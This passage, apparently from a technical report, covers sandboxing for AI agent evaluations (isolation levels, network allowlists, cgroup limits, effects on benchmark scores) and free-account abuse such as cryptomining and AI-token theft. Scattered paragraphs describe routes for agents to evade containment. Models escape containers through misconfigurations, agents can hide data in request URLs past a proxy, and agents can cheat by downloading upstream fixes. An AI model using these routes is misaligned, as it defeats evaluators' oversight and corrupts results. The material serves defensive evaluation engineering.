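Host isolation on Kubernetes also varies between tasks. If a task does not define its own container, the plugin's default container runs on gVisor. If a task defines a container but names no sandbox type, METR says it runs as an ordinary container unless the platform's operator has changed the default. METR's own software for importing older tasks leaves the sandbox type unset on every container without a GPU. METR warns users to check that gVisor is on rather than assume it.

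Proxmox is an open-source system for managing virtual machines, and UK AISI recommends the Proxmox plugin for high-risk evaluations. The plugin does not accept Docker's configuration files, so evaluators can't reuse a container task unchanged, and a line that switched off the network in Docker has no effect. They have to set up and test the virtual machine's network separately. The version on Python's public package index is an empty placeholder, and AISI directs users to install the plugin from source.

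### Three tests worked through

An evaluator might apply the three axes to some common tests as follows.

| Axis | Questions with a Python tool | Software repair | Offensive security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Python only | shell and file editor | shell and attack tools |
| Host | ordinary container | gVisor on a cluster | virtual machine |
| Network | nothing | nothing, or named package hosts | the test's own machines |

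*Questions with a Python tool.* The model answers mathematics questions and may run Python to calculate. The most likely problem is a mistake, such as a program that never ends. An ordinary container is enough if the machine holds nothing valuable. If it does, the evaluator could use gVisor, which would slow mathematics only slightly. The network should be off, partly because the answers may be online. Inspect's defaults already provide an ordinary container with the network off. If the test needs extra Python libraries, the evaluator can add them through a Dockerfile, the recipe for a container's image, without turning the network on. Each question gets its own sandbox, so the model can't leave notes for the next one.

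*Software repair.* The agent needs a shell to run a project's tests. It also installs packages, so strangers' code runs next to other tests on a shared machine. That justifies using gVisor, as long as the evaluator first confirms that correct solutions pass in it. METR's Kata microVMs provide stronger isolation but can be slow for this kind of work, because by default the platform records each program start before allowing it. On half a processor, a loop that started programs one after another reached about 35 starts a second with recording and about 410 without it. Recording made no difference to speed when 64 loops ran at once, so the slowdown affects builds that do one thing at a time.

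The network is the difficult axis to set for this test. An example allowlist from METR contains the two addresses that serve Python packages. METR's proxy lets a strict sandbox download from listed hosts but blocks nearly all uploads, so the agent can copy a project from GitHub but not send changes back. The proxy cannot stop an agent from hiding a little data in the address of a page it requests. An allowlist also does not prevent cheating. Many repair benchmarks use real bugs that the project's developers fixed long ago, so the agent could download a later release and copy the repair. Putting every package into the image beforehand and switching the network off avoids both problems, but then the benchmark no longer tests whether the agent can choose and install packages itself.

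A missing allowlist entry can distort the scores, because the agent's connection fails, the platform reports no error, and the failure looks like a weakness in the model. METR recommends doing one small run before a large one.

*Offensive security.* The agent attacks a deliberately vulnerable machine and looks for a hidden string. Restricting its tools would defeat the purpose of the test, so containment has to come from the other two axes. A virtual machine is the sensible choice because the agent is supposed to be good at finding flaws, and a target with a vulnerable kernel needs its own kernel anyway. The agent and its target should share a private network with no route outside. METR requires the network to be closed by default in all tests of hacking skill, and opens it only to targets that the test explicitly includes. If another container holds the answers, it should have no network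 connection. The harness can still read the answers because it does not use the sandbox's network.

### Users, and sandboxes for rent

UK AISI says it helped three organisations adopt the plugins: METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour) and the US government's Centre for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* adds that Apollo dropped its own evaluation software after a three-month trial of Inspect, citing secure sandboxes among the features that would have taken it months to build. This is good evidence that the toolkit saves work but little evidence that it is secure, since none of these organisations has published a comparison of how well the plugins contain an agent.

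Evaluators can now also rent sandboxes. AISI's list of providers includes Daytona and Modal, two companies that run sandboxes in their own clouds. *Inspect Sandboxes*, from Inspect creator JJ Allaire's company Meridian Labs, describes the package that connects Inspect to both. The harness stays on the evaluator's machine, and each test case gets a fresh sandbox at the provider. Evaluators don't need Docker or a cluster, and they can run more cases at once than would fit on one machine. Modal's version cannot run several cooperating containers, so a security test with a separate target would need Daytona or one of AISI's own plugins.

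Renting has a real safety advantage. An agent that escapes lands on the provider's machine, far from the evaluator's credentials and files. But the evaluator then relies on the provider for several things that are hard to see from outside:

- how strong the sandbox is, and how quickly the provider installs security fixes
- whether the provider keeps customers apart, since an escape could now harm a stranger
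- what the sandbox can contact when nobody has set a rule
- who can read the task files, which may include hidden tests or attack code, and whether deletion really removes them.

The self-hosted version of Daytona that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested ran containers in privileged mode, although Daytona's cloud service may be set up differently. METR says that its network guarantees apply only to its Kubernetes sandboxes and that users of Modal or similar services should verify the isolation themselves. METR's rule that model credentials stay in the runner applies with every provider.

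A rented sandbox can also make results harder to interpret, because a command may time out when the agent's program is too slow or when the connection to the provider fails. Inspect has a field in which a provider can report the reason, but not every provider fills it in. In an example from UK AISI, the scorer counts a timeout as a wrong answer if the provider reports that the command ran too long or gives no reason. If the provider reports that the sandbox did not respond, or that it cannot tell what happened, the test case ends in an error. A stricter scorer can count a timeout as a wrong answer only if the provider reports that the command ran too long.

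### What the protocol leaves to the evaluator

UK AISI intends the protocol to help technical staff and the senior person responsible for an evaluation decide case by case. They must estimate how capable the model is and whether it might act against them, which is often what the evaluation is meant to find out. In 2025 AISI was mainly concerned about agents damaging infrastructure by accident, and it described defences against models that attack their sandboxes as future research. An evaluator who chose a level on that basis should revisit it for each stronger model.

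The protocol also grades only the boundary that the evaluator intends, so a test can have the right level on all three axes and still have a setting that makes the level meaningless. In SandboxEscapeBench, UK AISI's benchmark of container escapes, models frequently got out through common misconfigurations. Inspect's automatic checks catch few of these. They cover shared folders, but AISI notes that a privileged container or access to Docker's management interface can still give an agent access to the host. Even evaluators who know the protocol well can have incidents, as AISI did in August 2026.

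METR has automated more of the checking. At the strict level, its platform stops with an error if it can't provide a strong sandbox, or if a task asks for network access that the evaluator has not allowed. At every level, it also rejects any sandbox setting that METR's engineers have not yet reviewed, including settings added by software updates. This is safer than searching for known bad settings, because a setting the engineers overlooked makes the run fail instead of leaving the sandbox insecure. METR still tells evaluators to check what a sandbox is allowed to reach before a sensitive run, and to have a person approve the agent's actions during high-risk tests.

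gVisor can look weaker than a plain container when tested from inside the sandbox, because some controls that are locked in the container appear open in gVisor. These controls belong to gVisor's substitute kernel, so changing them does not affect the host. METR therefore advises evaluators who score escape attempts to check whether the agent reached the host.

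## CPU, memory and time limits, and what they did to benchmark scores

An isolation level determines what a sandbox can reach, but not how much of the machine it can use, so evaluators cap CPU, memory, processes, disk and time separately. These caps affect scores because an agent whose program runs out of memory or time usually fails the task, even if its approach was good.

### How Linux enforces each limit

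Container software puts each sandbox's processes in a cgroup, which Linux presents as a folder of files, one for each setting. Docker or Kubernetes writes numbers into these files, and the kernel applies them to every process in the group, including those that start later. The settings below are from cgroup v2, the current version, which the Linux kernel documentation describes in *Control Group v2*.

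The CPU setting, cpu.max, holds two numbers, a quota and a period, both in microseconds. The group can use up to the quota of processor time in each period, so the number of cores it gets is the quota divided by the period. "200000 100000" means two cores. A program that keeps eight threads busy on eight cores uses up its 200 milliseconds of processor time in 25 milliseconds, and the kernel pauses it for the other 75, so it takes longer but gets no error.

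A group has two memory limits. When it goes over memory.high, the kernel slows its processes and tries to reclaim memory, for instance by dropping copies of files that it can read from disk again. The kernel never kills a process for crossing this limit, so usage can go past it in extreme cases. The hard limit is memory.max. If a group reaches it and the kernel can't free enough memory, the kernel's out-of-memory killer ends a process in the group without letting it save its work or report an error. The killer may end one compiler out of eight and leave the others running in a broken build. The memory.oom.group option makes it kill the whole group or nothing.

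The pids.max setting caps the number of processes and threads. At the cap, starting another process fails with an error that most programs print as "Resource temporarily unavailable". The io.max setting limits the speed of disk reads and writes, and a program over the limit has to wait. It does not limit disk space, so evaluators need a separate storage cap.

All these settings default to "max", which means no limit. Of the five products Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared, only gVisor, running under Docker, had a finite default cap on processes, and it was high, at 76,946. Daytona let operators set CPU, memory and storage quotas but not a process cap, so adding one would require changing its source code.

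A program may also get the wrong figure for its available memory, because gVisor and Daytona's containers reported the host's total, 64 GB in this case, instead of the program's own allocation. A database that sizes its cache from that figure would make it far too large and hit the memory limit. The microVMs reported their own memory.

Some evaluators use an older, simpler method and cap the address space of each process. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex worked in containers on a machine with 32 virtual cores and 64 GB of memory. Because its programs occasionally used excessive memory, the researchers limited each process to about 6 GB of address space. The kernel refuses requests above the cap, so a Python program gets an error it can catch instead of being killed. But the cap applies to each process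 separately, and a dozen processes near the limit could still fill the machine's memory.

### Thirty sandboxes on one host

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, measured how much CPU and memory coding agents use when nothing restricts them. They recorded 144 runs on software-repair tasks, on a machine with 24 cores and 128 GB of memory. The agents averaged only 13% of one core with one model and 8% with the other. Each container used about 185 MB of memory while its agent was thinking. Running tests or installing packages typically raised that to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two, and the heaviest tasks reached 4 GB.

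Memory therefore limits the number of sandboxes. At 4 GB each, 32 would fill the machine exactly, so a sensible evaluator would run 30 and leave 8 GB for the host's software. Those 30 agents would need only about 4 of the 24 cores, at 13% of a core each.

If the evaluator starts these 30 sandboxes without limits, one agent can disrupt the others with a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself. Copies of a small program use little memory, so the host tends to run out of process slots first. Commands in the other 29 sandboxes then fail because they can't start, and an administrator may not be able to start the program needed to kill the fork bomb. If the agent's program instead fills memory at 3 GB a second, the fastest growth that Zheng and colleagues measured, the host runs out in about 40 seconds. The out-of-memory killer then chooses a process from the whole machine and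 may kill another sandbox's tests or the harness.

Suppose each sandbox is limited to two cores, 4 GB of memory and 1,024 processes. The fork bomb stops growing at 1,024 processes, and its copies compete for the two cores. The evaluator can end them all by writing to cgroup.kill, which kills every process in the group, including those just starting. The kernel kills the memory-filling program when it reaches 4 GB and kills nothing outside that program's cgroup. The other sandboxes keep working in both cases. These caps don't stop one person from opening thousands of sandboxes, so shared platforms also set quotas for each user.

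### Reserving the peak or sharing the memory

Giving thirty sandboxes 4 GB each is safe but wasteful. In the most extreme task, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB and averaged 264 MB. Zheng and colleagues calculate that setting the limit at the peak wastes over 90% of the memory, while setting it at the average kills programs the first time their memory use spikes.

The usual compromise is overcommitting, or setting ceilings that add up to more than the host has. This is fairly safe for CPU, since a busy moment slows everything down but kills nothing. It is riskier for memory, because processes may be killed if too many sandboxes peak at once. Suppose 100 sandboxes run on the same host, each with a 4 GB ceiling. Together they use about 19 GB when idle, so with 8 GB reserved for the host, about 26 can peak at once. In Zheng and colleagues' data, peak demand occurred less than 2% of the time, so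 on average about two would be at their peak.

That is comfortable only if the peaks are independent. If an evaluator starts 100 copies of one task together, many of them will probably install packages at about the same time. If too many peaks coincide, the host runs out of memory, and a test can fail because of the memory other tests are using.

Past runs are a poor guide to how much memory to set aside, because peak memory varied twentyfold between tasks. Agents also repeatedly reran failing tests without cleaning up, which left 502 MB in use in the worst case, so a memory cap that is high enough for the first test run may kill the fifth. Zheng and colleagues propose giving each command its own cgroup, slowing or freezing the command instead of killing it, and telling the agent that the command used too much memory so that it can try something lighter. They replayed recorded memory use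 from three agents that together needed 1,233 MB when only 1,100 MB was available. Without isolation the kernel killed one agent, but with their prototype all three finished. This was a small test on a modified kernel, so it is only evidence that the idea can work.

Inspect's default limits only partly protect this host. According to AISI, Inspect runs twice as many Docker sandboxes at once as there are processors. That would be 48 here, and they would need 192 GB if they all reached a 4 GB peak together. Inspect also runs only as many commands at once as there are processors, and 24 commands at 4 GB each need 96 GB. But neither default stops a single command from using all of the host's resources. The evaluator has to set that cap in a Docker Compose file. AISI's example allows one core and half a gigabyte, and many of the repair tasks would probably fail with so little.

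### Time limits

A wall-clock timeout counts all elapsed time, even when the program is idle. For an agent, that includes waiting for the model, which took 40 to 45% of the total time in Zheng and colleagues' runs. A slow model provider or a tight CPU cap therefore leaves the agent less time to work. Run times also vary by chance. In three runs with the same model, one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, so a five-minute limit would have failed only the first run.

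Evaluations usually have several timeouts. Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents solve tasks by typing commands, sets separate limits for building the environment, for the agent's work and for the program that grades it. An example task file from Harbor allows 600 seconds for building the environment, 120 for the agent and 120 for the grader. Inspect also lets a tool limit a single command. If the command times out, the model normally receives the error and can try another approach. Some sandboxes retry a timed-out command in case the container service was at fault. A retried command that adds a line to a file could add it twice, so tool authors can turn retries off. Inspect also caps file reads at 100 MB. Reading a larger file produces an error, but overlong command output does not.

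In September 2025 the company OpenBlock Labs submitted a result that would have taken first place on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the company had given its agent 30 minutes for every task, when most tasks allowed five. This lengthened the limit on 75 tasks and shortened it on three. The maintainers removed the score, though they believed the company had acted in good faith. It resubmitted with the correct limits the next day and came first again, which showed that the extra time had not decided the ranking.

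### Anthropic's experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0

*Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduces version 2.0 of the benchmark, which has 89 tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution and tests that check the result. The maintainers recommend an amount of CPU and memory for each task. Anthropic looked into these recommendations in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) after its scores did not match the official leaderboard and as many as 6% of its tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

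The cause was the way Anthropic's system enforced the recommendations. Container systems have two memory settings, a guaranteed amount reserved in advance and a ceiling above which they kill the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended value, so even a momentary spike above it got the container killed. The official leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers exceed their allocation for a while.

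Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource configurations, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

| Resources | Infrastructure failures | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| up to three times that amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within chance variation (p = 0.40) |
| no cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

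Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources mostly just reduced crashes. The crash rate fell by 3.7 percentage points (p < 0.001), but the score barely changed. Anthropic found that most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, because the agent had hit the memory limit while pursuing an approach that would not have worked.

Beyond three times the baseline, failures fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided failure had become a success, more than 2 points of the gain would remain. Anthropic attributes them to approaches that only work with generous resources, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory. It does not report the effects of CPU and memory separately, so some of the gain may come from programs that finished in time.

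One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the standard Python packages for data science. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which takes far less memory, so the memory cap determines which approach succeeds. Tight limits favour agents that use few resources, while loose limits favour agents that make good use of heavy tools. Anthropic considers both abilities worth testing, but a single score reported without the limits doesn't distinguish between them.

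The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. On Terminal-Bench, the scores of several Claude models moved in the same direction, but by different amounts. Anthropic did not test other companies' models rigorously.

### Correct solutions that failed

Low resource limits protect the host, but they can also make an agent with the right answer fail. Terminal-Bench 2.1, released in May 2026, repaired 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), eight of these had limits too low for at least one valid approach to finish reliably, whether that was the reference solution or one that a leading model had found.

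*Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, compared 19 agents on the original and repaired versions. The repairs raised scores by up to 12 points but did not reorder the agents much. The two rankings correlated at 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is good evidence that bad limits distort scores more than the broad ranking. It is weaker evidence about the order of agents with similar scores, because they can swap places without lowering the correlation much. The comparison also covers every kind of repair, including fixes to outdated packages and unclear instructions, so it does not isolate the effect of resource limits.

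Chance produces similarly large differences. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a version of SWE-bench and found that a score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. An outsider who sees a four-point lead on one run can't tell whether it comes from skill, luck or a bigger machine. Anthropic also noticed that its pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but it did not measure this.

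### Publishing the limits

Anthropic advises benchmark authors to specify a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher ceiling for each task, and to choose both by experiment. Scores at the two levels should differ by no more than chance variation. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended amount met this test and cut infrastructure failures by roughly two-thirds. Other benchmarks will need different multiples, so authors should publish the ones they use. Anthropic also suggests running public coding benchmarks at several times and on several days, and being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the limits are documented and matched.

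Anthropic's advice moves some of the risk back to the host. If each of 60 sandboxes has a guaranteed 2 GB and a 6 GB ceiling, the guarantees fit on the 128 GB machine but the ceilings add up to 360 GB. The evaluator therefore either overcommits memory or buys more.

Anthropic applied the method to its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to a summary of the result in *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Anthropic guaranteed the recommended resources, capped usage at three times that amount and kept the original time limits. The model scored 82% over 445 attempts. OpenAI's 75.1% for GPT-5.4 came from a different harness, so the two scores are still not directly comparable.

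Current tools have explicit settings for how resource limits are enforced, though not quite in the form Anthropic recommends. Harbor's *Managing Resources* lists five enforcement policies, which an evaluator can choose separately for CPU and memory.

| Policy | Guaranteed amount | Hard ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| limit | no | yes |
| request | yes | no |
| guarantee | yes | yes |
| ignore | no | no |
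| auto | depends on the sandbox provider | depends on the sandbox provider |

A task file gives one figure for memory. The "guarantee" policy uses it as both the minimum and the maximum, the strict setup that caused Anthropic's crashes. With "auto", the same task can have a hard memory limit at one provider and none at another. Harbor won't start a run if the provider can't apply the chosen policy.

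Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method in version 4.0, later in 2026. The maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. Gian Segato, who wrote the Anthropic study, ran the calibration. Terminal-Bench now gives agents eight hours for every task. The leading models rarely or never reach the limit, but a stuck agent can occupy its share of a host for the full eight hours. Any change to an agent's resources now requires a new major version and fresh runs, so scores from before and after the change no longer appear side by side. Snorkel AI, which contributed tasks, now lists version 4.1 on its page *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2025).

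Moving a task to another harness can still drop a published limit. According to Meridian Labs' *Task Format*, when Inspect runs a task written for Harbor, it uses the CPU and memory figures in the task file over any in the Docker Compose file, but ignores the agent's time limit. Evaluators who want a score comparable with the leaderboard have to set that limit themselves.

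## Cryptomining on free accounts, and the quotas and rate limits meant to stop it

Limits on a single sandbox do little to stop abuse on a platform with free accounts, because one person can register thousands of times and get a new allowance each time. People who do this have mostly wanted to mine cryptocurrency, which means running long calculations to earn new coins from a currency's network. Mining on ordinary rented machines usually earns less than the machines cost, so it is usually profitable only if someone else pays for them.

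### PURPLEURCHIN and Automated Libra

In October 2022 the cloud-security company Sysdig described a large cryptomining operation it named PURPLEURCHIN. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) counted more than 30 accounts on GitHub, 2,000 on Heroku and 900 on Buddy. GitHub hosts software projects, and its Actions service builds and tests their code on GitHub's machines. Heroku runs web applications, and Buddy is another build service. All three gave new users some free computing. Others were also abusing GitHub at the time. Trend Micro's *Unpacking Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Miners That Abuse GitHub Actions and Azure Virtual Machines* identified over a thousand repositories that used Actions to mine.

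In January 2023, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published far larger numbers in *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*. Unit 42 calls the group Automated Libra, places it in South Africa and traces its activity to August 2019. From 250 GB of the group's container data, Unit 42 identified more than 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them on Heroku. Sysdig had counted only the accounts it came across, which probably explains most of the difference. Sign-ups on GitHub peaked at three to five a minute in November 2022, the month after Sysdig's report, so publicity doesn't seem to have slowed the group.

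The platforms had defences against bulk sign-up, and the group automated its way past each of them.

| Check at sign-up | What the check assumes | How the group passed it |
|---|---|---|
| few sign-ups per network address | one person has few addresses | a commercial VPN with servers around the world |
| a real web browser | bots contact the site directly | software that operated an ordinary browser |
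| a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant for humans | software cannot solve it | speech recognition and simple image analysis |
| a confirmation email | a person reads the mailbox | scripts that read the mail |

Some services also require a credit card. Unit 42 found unpaid balances on several accounts, one of them for $190, and concluded that the group had used fake or stolen cards.

The mining ran inside what looked like ordinary build jobs. The group used each GitHub repository for a day or two, gave the jobs random names and started dozens of miners at once. Most criminals who mine on other people's processors use XMRig, a well-known program that security tools recognise. PURPLEURCHIN used a less common miner and launched it from Node.js, which web developers run all the time. Miners also usually connect to a pool, a public server that divides the work among many machines, and a provider can watch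 for connections to known pools. PURPLEURCHIN's miners connected to the group's own relay instead, which also hid its wallet addresses from the provider.

### What the mining cost and what it earned

Morin estimates that each free account cost GitHub $15 a month. To earn $137, the group would have needed several thousand accounts and about $103,000 worth of GitHub's computing, or roughly $750 for every dollar earned. The true ratio was probably lower. The estimate uses the price paying customers are charged, which is presumably more than GitHub's own cost. It also appears to model the mining of Monero, which the group was not mining at the time. Hindustan Times' *Crypto-miners are quietly colonising computers* reports that another Sysdig study from 2022 put the victim's cost at $53 per dollar mined on hijacked machines.

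The waste didn't matter to the group because it paid for almost none of it. The income per account did matter, and Morin's figures imply it was about two cents a month. Any sign-up step that actually cost the group more than that would have made the business unprofitable. This explains the effort it put into automation, and suggests that a platform can deter mining with a small cost per account, as long as software can't avoid it.

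### From coins to model access

Netlify, which builds and hosts websites, saw a similar campaign between September and November 2024. According to Netlify, the attackers signed up with about 3,200 email addresses that led to only 46 mailboxes, because many mail services ignore whatever follows a plus sign in an address. Their jobs often ran a miner for 10 or 15 minutes alongside a website build. The campaign's wallets had received about $6,500 in total, some of it as early as 2021. Netlify estimates that the campaign cost the affected cloud companies a combined $20,000 to $30,000 in each active month.

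By 2026 people were using the same trick to steal something more valuable, AI tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure the use of their models, and many companies give new customers some free. Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, said in May that token thieves made up one in six new sign-ups at AI firms. Roberts (2026), in *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking havoc*, adds that the thieves resell the tokens or use them for their own schemes, and that their agents can use up an allowance in minutes, before anyone at the company can step in. Some startups have ended free trials.

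Lin and Wang, in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, write that Stripe's filter blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four AI companies in two months and prevented an estimated $4.4 million in losses, or about $8 a trial. Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* gives a later figure of 3.3 million risky sign-ups at eight companies in one month. Stripe sells the filter, so it has an interest in large numbers. Its statements about growth range from a doubling in six months to a sixfold rise in about three, so the upward trend is more believable than any particular rate.

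Thieves can sell stolen model access to people who would otherwise pay the AI company, so an account with $8 of free tokens may be worth dollars to a thief, where a miner would have made cents. A sign-up cost that makes mining unprofitable therefore does little to deter resellers. Google expects criminals to favour stealing model access over mining on hijacked machines, according to a report covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

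### Evaluation platforms and their rules

Much like a build service, a public evaluation platform runs strangers' code for free on its own machines, often with GPUs. Its operators also want newcomers such as students to be able to enter easily, which makes it easy for scripts to enter too.

Kaggle, Google's machine-learning competition site, has long given users who verify a phone number about 30 hours of GPU time a week. Its competitions often allow around five submissions a day, and many run each submitted program without internet access and with a time limit of several hours. EvalAI, an open-source competition platform, lets organisers cap submissions per day, per month and in total.

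Hugging Face offers free GPU time on Spaces, its service for hosting demonstrations of AI models. Hugging Face's *Spaces ZeroGPU* lists daily quotas of two minutes for a visitor without an account, five for a free account, 40 for a paying subscriber and 60 for an enterprise user. To host a GPU demonstration, a free user needs a verified email and an account more than 30 days old. Subscribers can buy extra time at $1 for ten minutes. At that price, a free account's allowance is worth 50 cents a day, or $15 a month, the same as Sysdig's figure for a GitHub account.

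All of these companies forbid mining. GitHub lists it as spam, along with fake accounts, and ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026) records Hugging Face's ban on mining and on proxies that get around its restrictions. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Colab, its free notebook service, also forbids using several accounts to escape limits. Google refuses to describe how it detects abuse because abusers would read the description. A ban on mining gives a company grounds to close an account, but someone with 100,000 accounts can lose many of them and keep mining.

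### How a rate limiter works

A quota caps how much a user consumes, and a rate limit caps how many requests a user makes in a given time. In late 2025, the sandbox provider Daytona gave every customer the same standard limit of 300 new sandboxes a minute (*Rate Limits*). Counting requests in each calendar minute is the obvious way to enforce such a limit, but it lets a user send 300 in the last second of one minute and 300 more in the first second of the next.

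A common method that avoids this is the token bucket, whose tokens have nothing to do with a language model's. Each user has an imaginary bucket that holds at most b tokens and refills at r tokens a second. Every request takes one token, and the limiter refuses a request if the bucket is empty. Over any period of t seconds, a user can spend whatever was in the bucket at the start, which is at most b, plus the r·t tokens that arrive in the meantime. The number of requests is therefore at most

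b + r·t

Suppose an operator sets the refill rate r to 5 requests a second and the bucket size b to 50. A user can then make at most 100 requests in ten seconds, 350 in a minute and 18,050 in an hour. The bucket size limits bursts, and the refill rate limits the long-run average. A researcher who starts 50 sandboxes at once and then reads the results for an hour stays within the limit.

The limiter counts requests regardless of the resources each one uses. If every sandbox runs for an hour, a user starting five a second will have 18,000 running at once. Platforms therefore also need a quota on resources in use. Daytona gives customers on its lowest tier a total of 10 processor cores, 10 GB of memory and 30 GB of storage, so they can run at most ten one-core sandboxes at once.

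### Accounts times quota

With N accounts and a quota of q for each, an abuser can take up to N × q. Per-account rate limits multiply the same way, admitting up to N × (b + r·t) requests. The abuser largely controls N, so lowering q may not reduce the total. If Hugging Face halved its free allowance, every honest free user would lose half their GPU time, while an abuser could make up the difference by registering twice as many accounts.

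Automated Libra's sign-up rate of three accounts a minute amounts to 4,320 a day. With a monthly allowance of $15 each, one day's accounts would provide about $65,000 of computing a month if they all stayed open for the month and used their whole allowance.

Limits can also fail this way inside a single customer's account. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an intruder who kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts (accounts for programs) to get past rate limits on AI models. A limit on the customer as a whole would have counted all of these accounts together, but it would not stop outsiders from using the customer's access. In July 2026, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a customer of the sandbox provider Modal had left a service open through which anyone on the internet could run code in the customer's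 sandboxes.

### What each remedy stops, and what it costs honest users

Services can count people instead of accounts more closely by ignoring the part of an email address after the plus sign. If every service had done this, Netlify's attackers would have looked like 46 users instead of 3,200, which would have cut the loss about seventyfold. Honest users would lose little except the convenience of separate test accounts. Limits per email domain or network are stricter but do more harm to honest users. Six domains supplied most of the Netlify addresses, but a limit tight enough to stop them would also stop a university class. About three-quarters of the traffic came from the networks of cloud providers, which many honest developers also use. PURPLEURCHIN's VPN would also have weakened a limit per network.

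*Account age.* Hugging Face's 30-day rule delays an abuser only once, because someone who keeps registering accounts will have new ones reaching the required age every day after the first month. Abusers can also avoid the wait by buying "aged" accounts, which DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found for sale.

Requiring a card stops casual abuse but not people with stolen cards. Prepayment is stronger because nobody can run up a bill and disappear. Daytona raises its limit to 100 cores only after the customer links a card and pays $25 in advance. Blocking virtual cards would turn away legitimate customers. In Every's *Transcript* of an interview, Emily Sands of Stripe says that these cards, which fraudsters like because they expire quickly, account for about 15% of legitimate card payments to AI companies.

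People without bank cards lose the most when platforms restrict free accounts. In July 2026 Hugging Face began to require a paid plan for new Spaces that use Gradio, a tool for building simple web pages for models, with an exception for its free GPU service. In the forum thread *Gradio SDK now marked as “Paid” when creating a new Space*, a non-profit that teaches 13- to 18-year-olds wrote that its summer course depended on free Spaces and that its students could not reasonably buy subscriptions. Another thread, *Official Community Complaint*, asked for the free processors back. Users there said the company had made no announcement, so there is no good reason to blame miners for the change. One newcomer could not use the last 60 seconds of a five-minute free GPU allowance because a Space required 61.

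Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts, because government documents are harder to get in bulk than email addresses. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic said it would ask some new customers for a government document and a live selfie. Such checks shut out people who have no suitable document or don't want to share one. They also don't end the trade in accounts, since DomainTools found sellers who claimed to have accounts that had already passed them.

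*Automatic scoring of sign-ups.* Stripe's filter uses the card, the device, the email domain and past payments, and Lin and Wang give its accuracy as 90%. Suppose that figure holds equally for abusers and honest customers, and that one sign-up in six is abusive. Out of 600 sign-ups, the filter would block 90 of the 100 abusers and 50 of the 500 honest customers, so more than a third of the people it blocks would be honest. A company can raise the threshold to block fewer honest customers, but then more abusers get in.

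Hugging Face's automatic checks have drawn complaints of this kind. In *"Flagged as abusive" false positive on ZeroGPU Space*, researchers say that the company paused the demonstration of their computer-vision paper and that they could not restart it. In April 2026, Hugging Face paused a protein-sequencing demonstration from the AI company InstaDeep as a suspected proxy, according to *Space flagged as "abusive, reason trojan proxy" need help unblocking*. Both accounts come from the demonstrations' owners, and neither is evidence of how often the checks are right.

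Blocking known mining pools barely affects honest users, but miners can get around it with a private relay. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a broader rule under which programs in a Space can connect to other machines only on the usual web ports, 80, 443 and 8080. That rule would have blocked PURPLEURCHIN's relay, which listened on ports between 12000 and 34000. It would not have stopped the relays in the Netlify campaign, which used ports 80 and 443.

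Sustained full load can be a sign of mining, because miners keep every available processor busy for as long as they can. It stands out among coding agents, which averaged 13% of one core or less in the measurements by Zheng and colleagues, but not in a competition where entrants train models, because training also keeps a GPU fully busy for hours. A miner that runs for ten minutes alongside a website build is also hard to tell from a slow build. Stopping jobs based on load alone would therefore stop some honest work, so it is better to have a person review the jobs that trigger a load alarm.

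Blocking outbound network access makes mining unprofitable, because a miner has to receive current puzzles and send back answers while they still count. Resale of model access also needs a connection. Daytona restricts the network on its two lowest tiers, and customers there cannot override the restriction for a sandbox. However, Daytona's *Network Limits (Firewall)* describes a long allowlist, since it has to suit every customer. The list covers package registries, code hosts, cloud storage, AI companies and general hosting services where anyone can run a program, so it limits outbound access without fully blocking it.

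An evaluation platform can be much stricter than a general sandbox provider, because its organisers know what the task needs. They can put the packages in the image or serve them from a package proxy (an internal server that stores copies), and block all other network access. Entrants then can't call an outside model or fetch a library that the organisers forgot. For a competition that scores submitted programs, this is the best remedy, since it removes the profit from mining without anyone having to judge who is honest.

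### Test answers that leak through the platform's own replies

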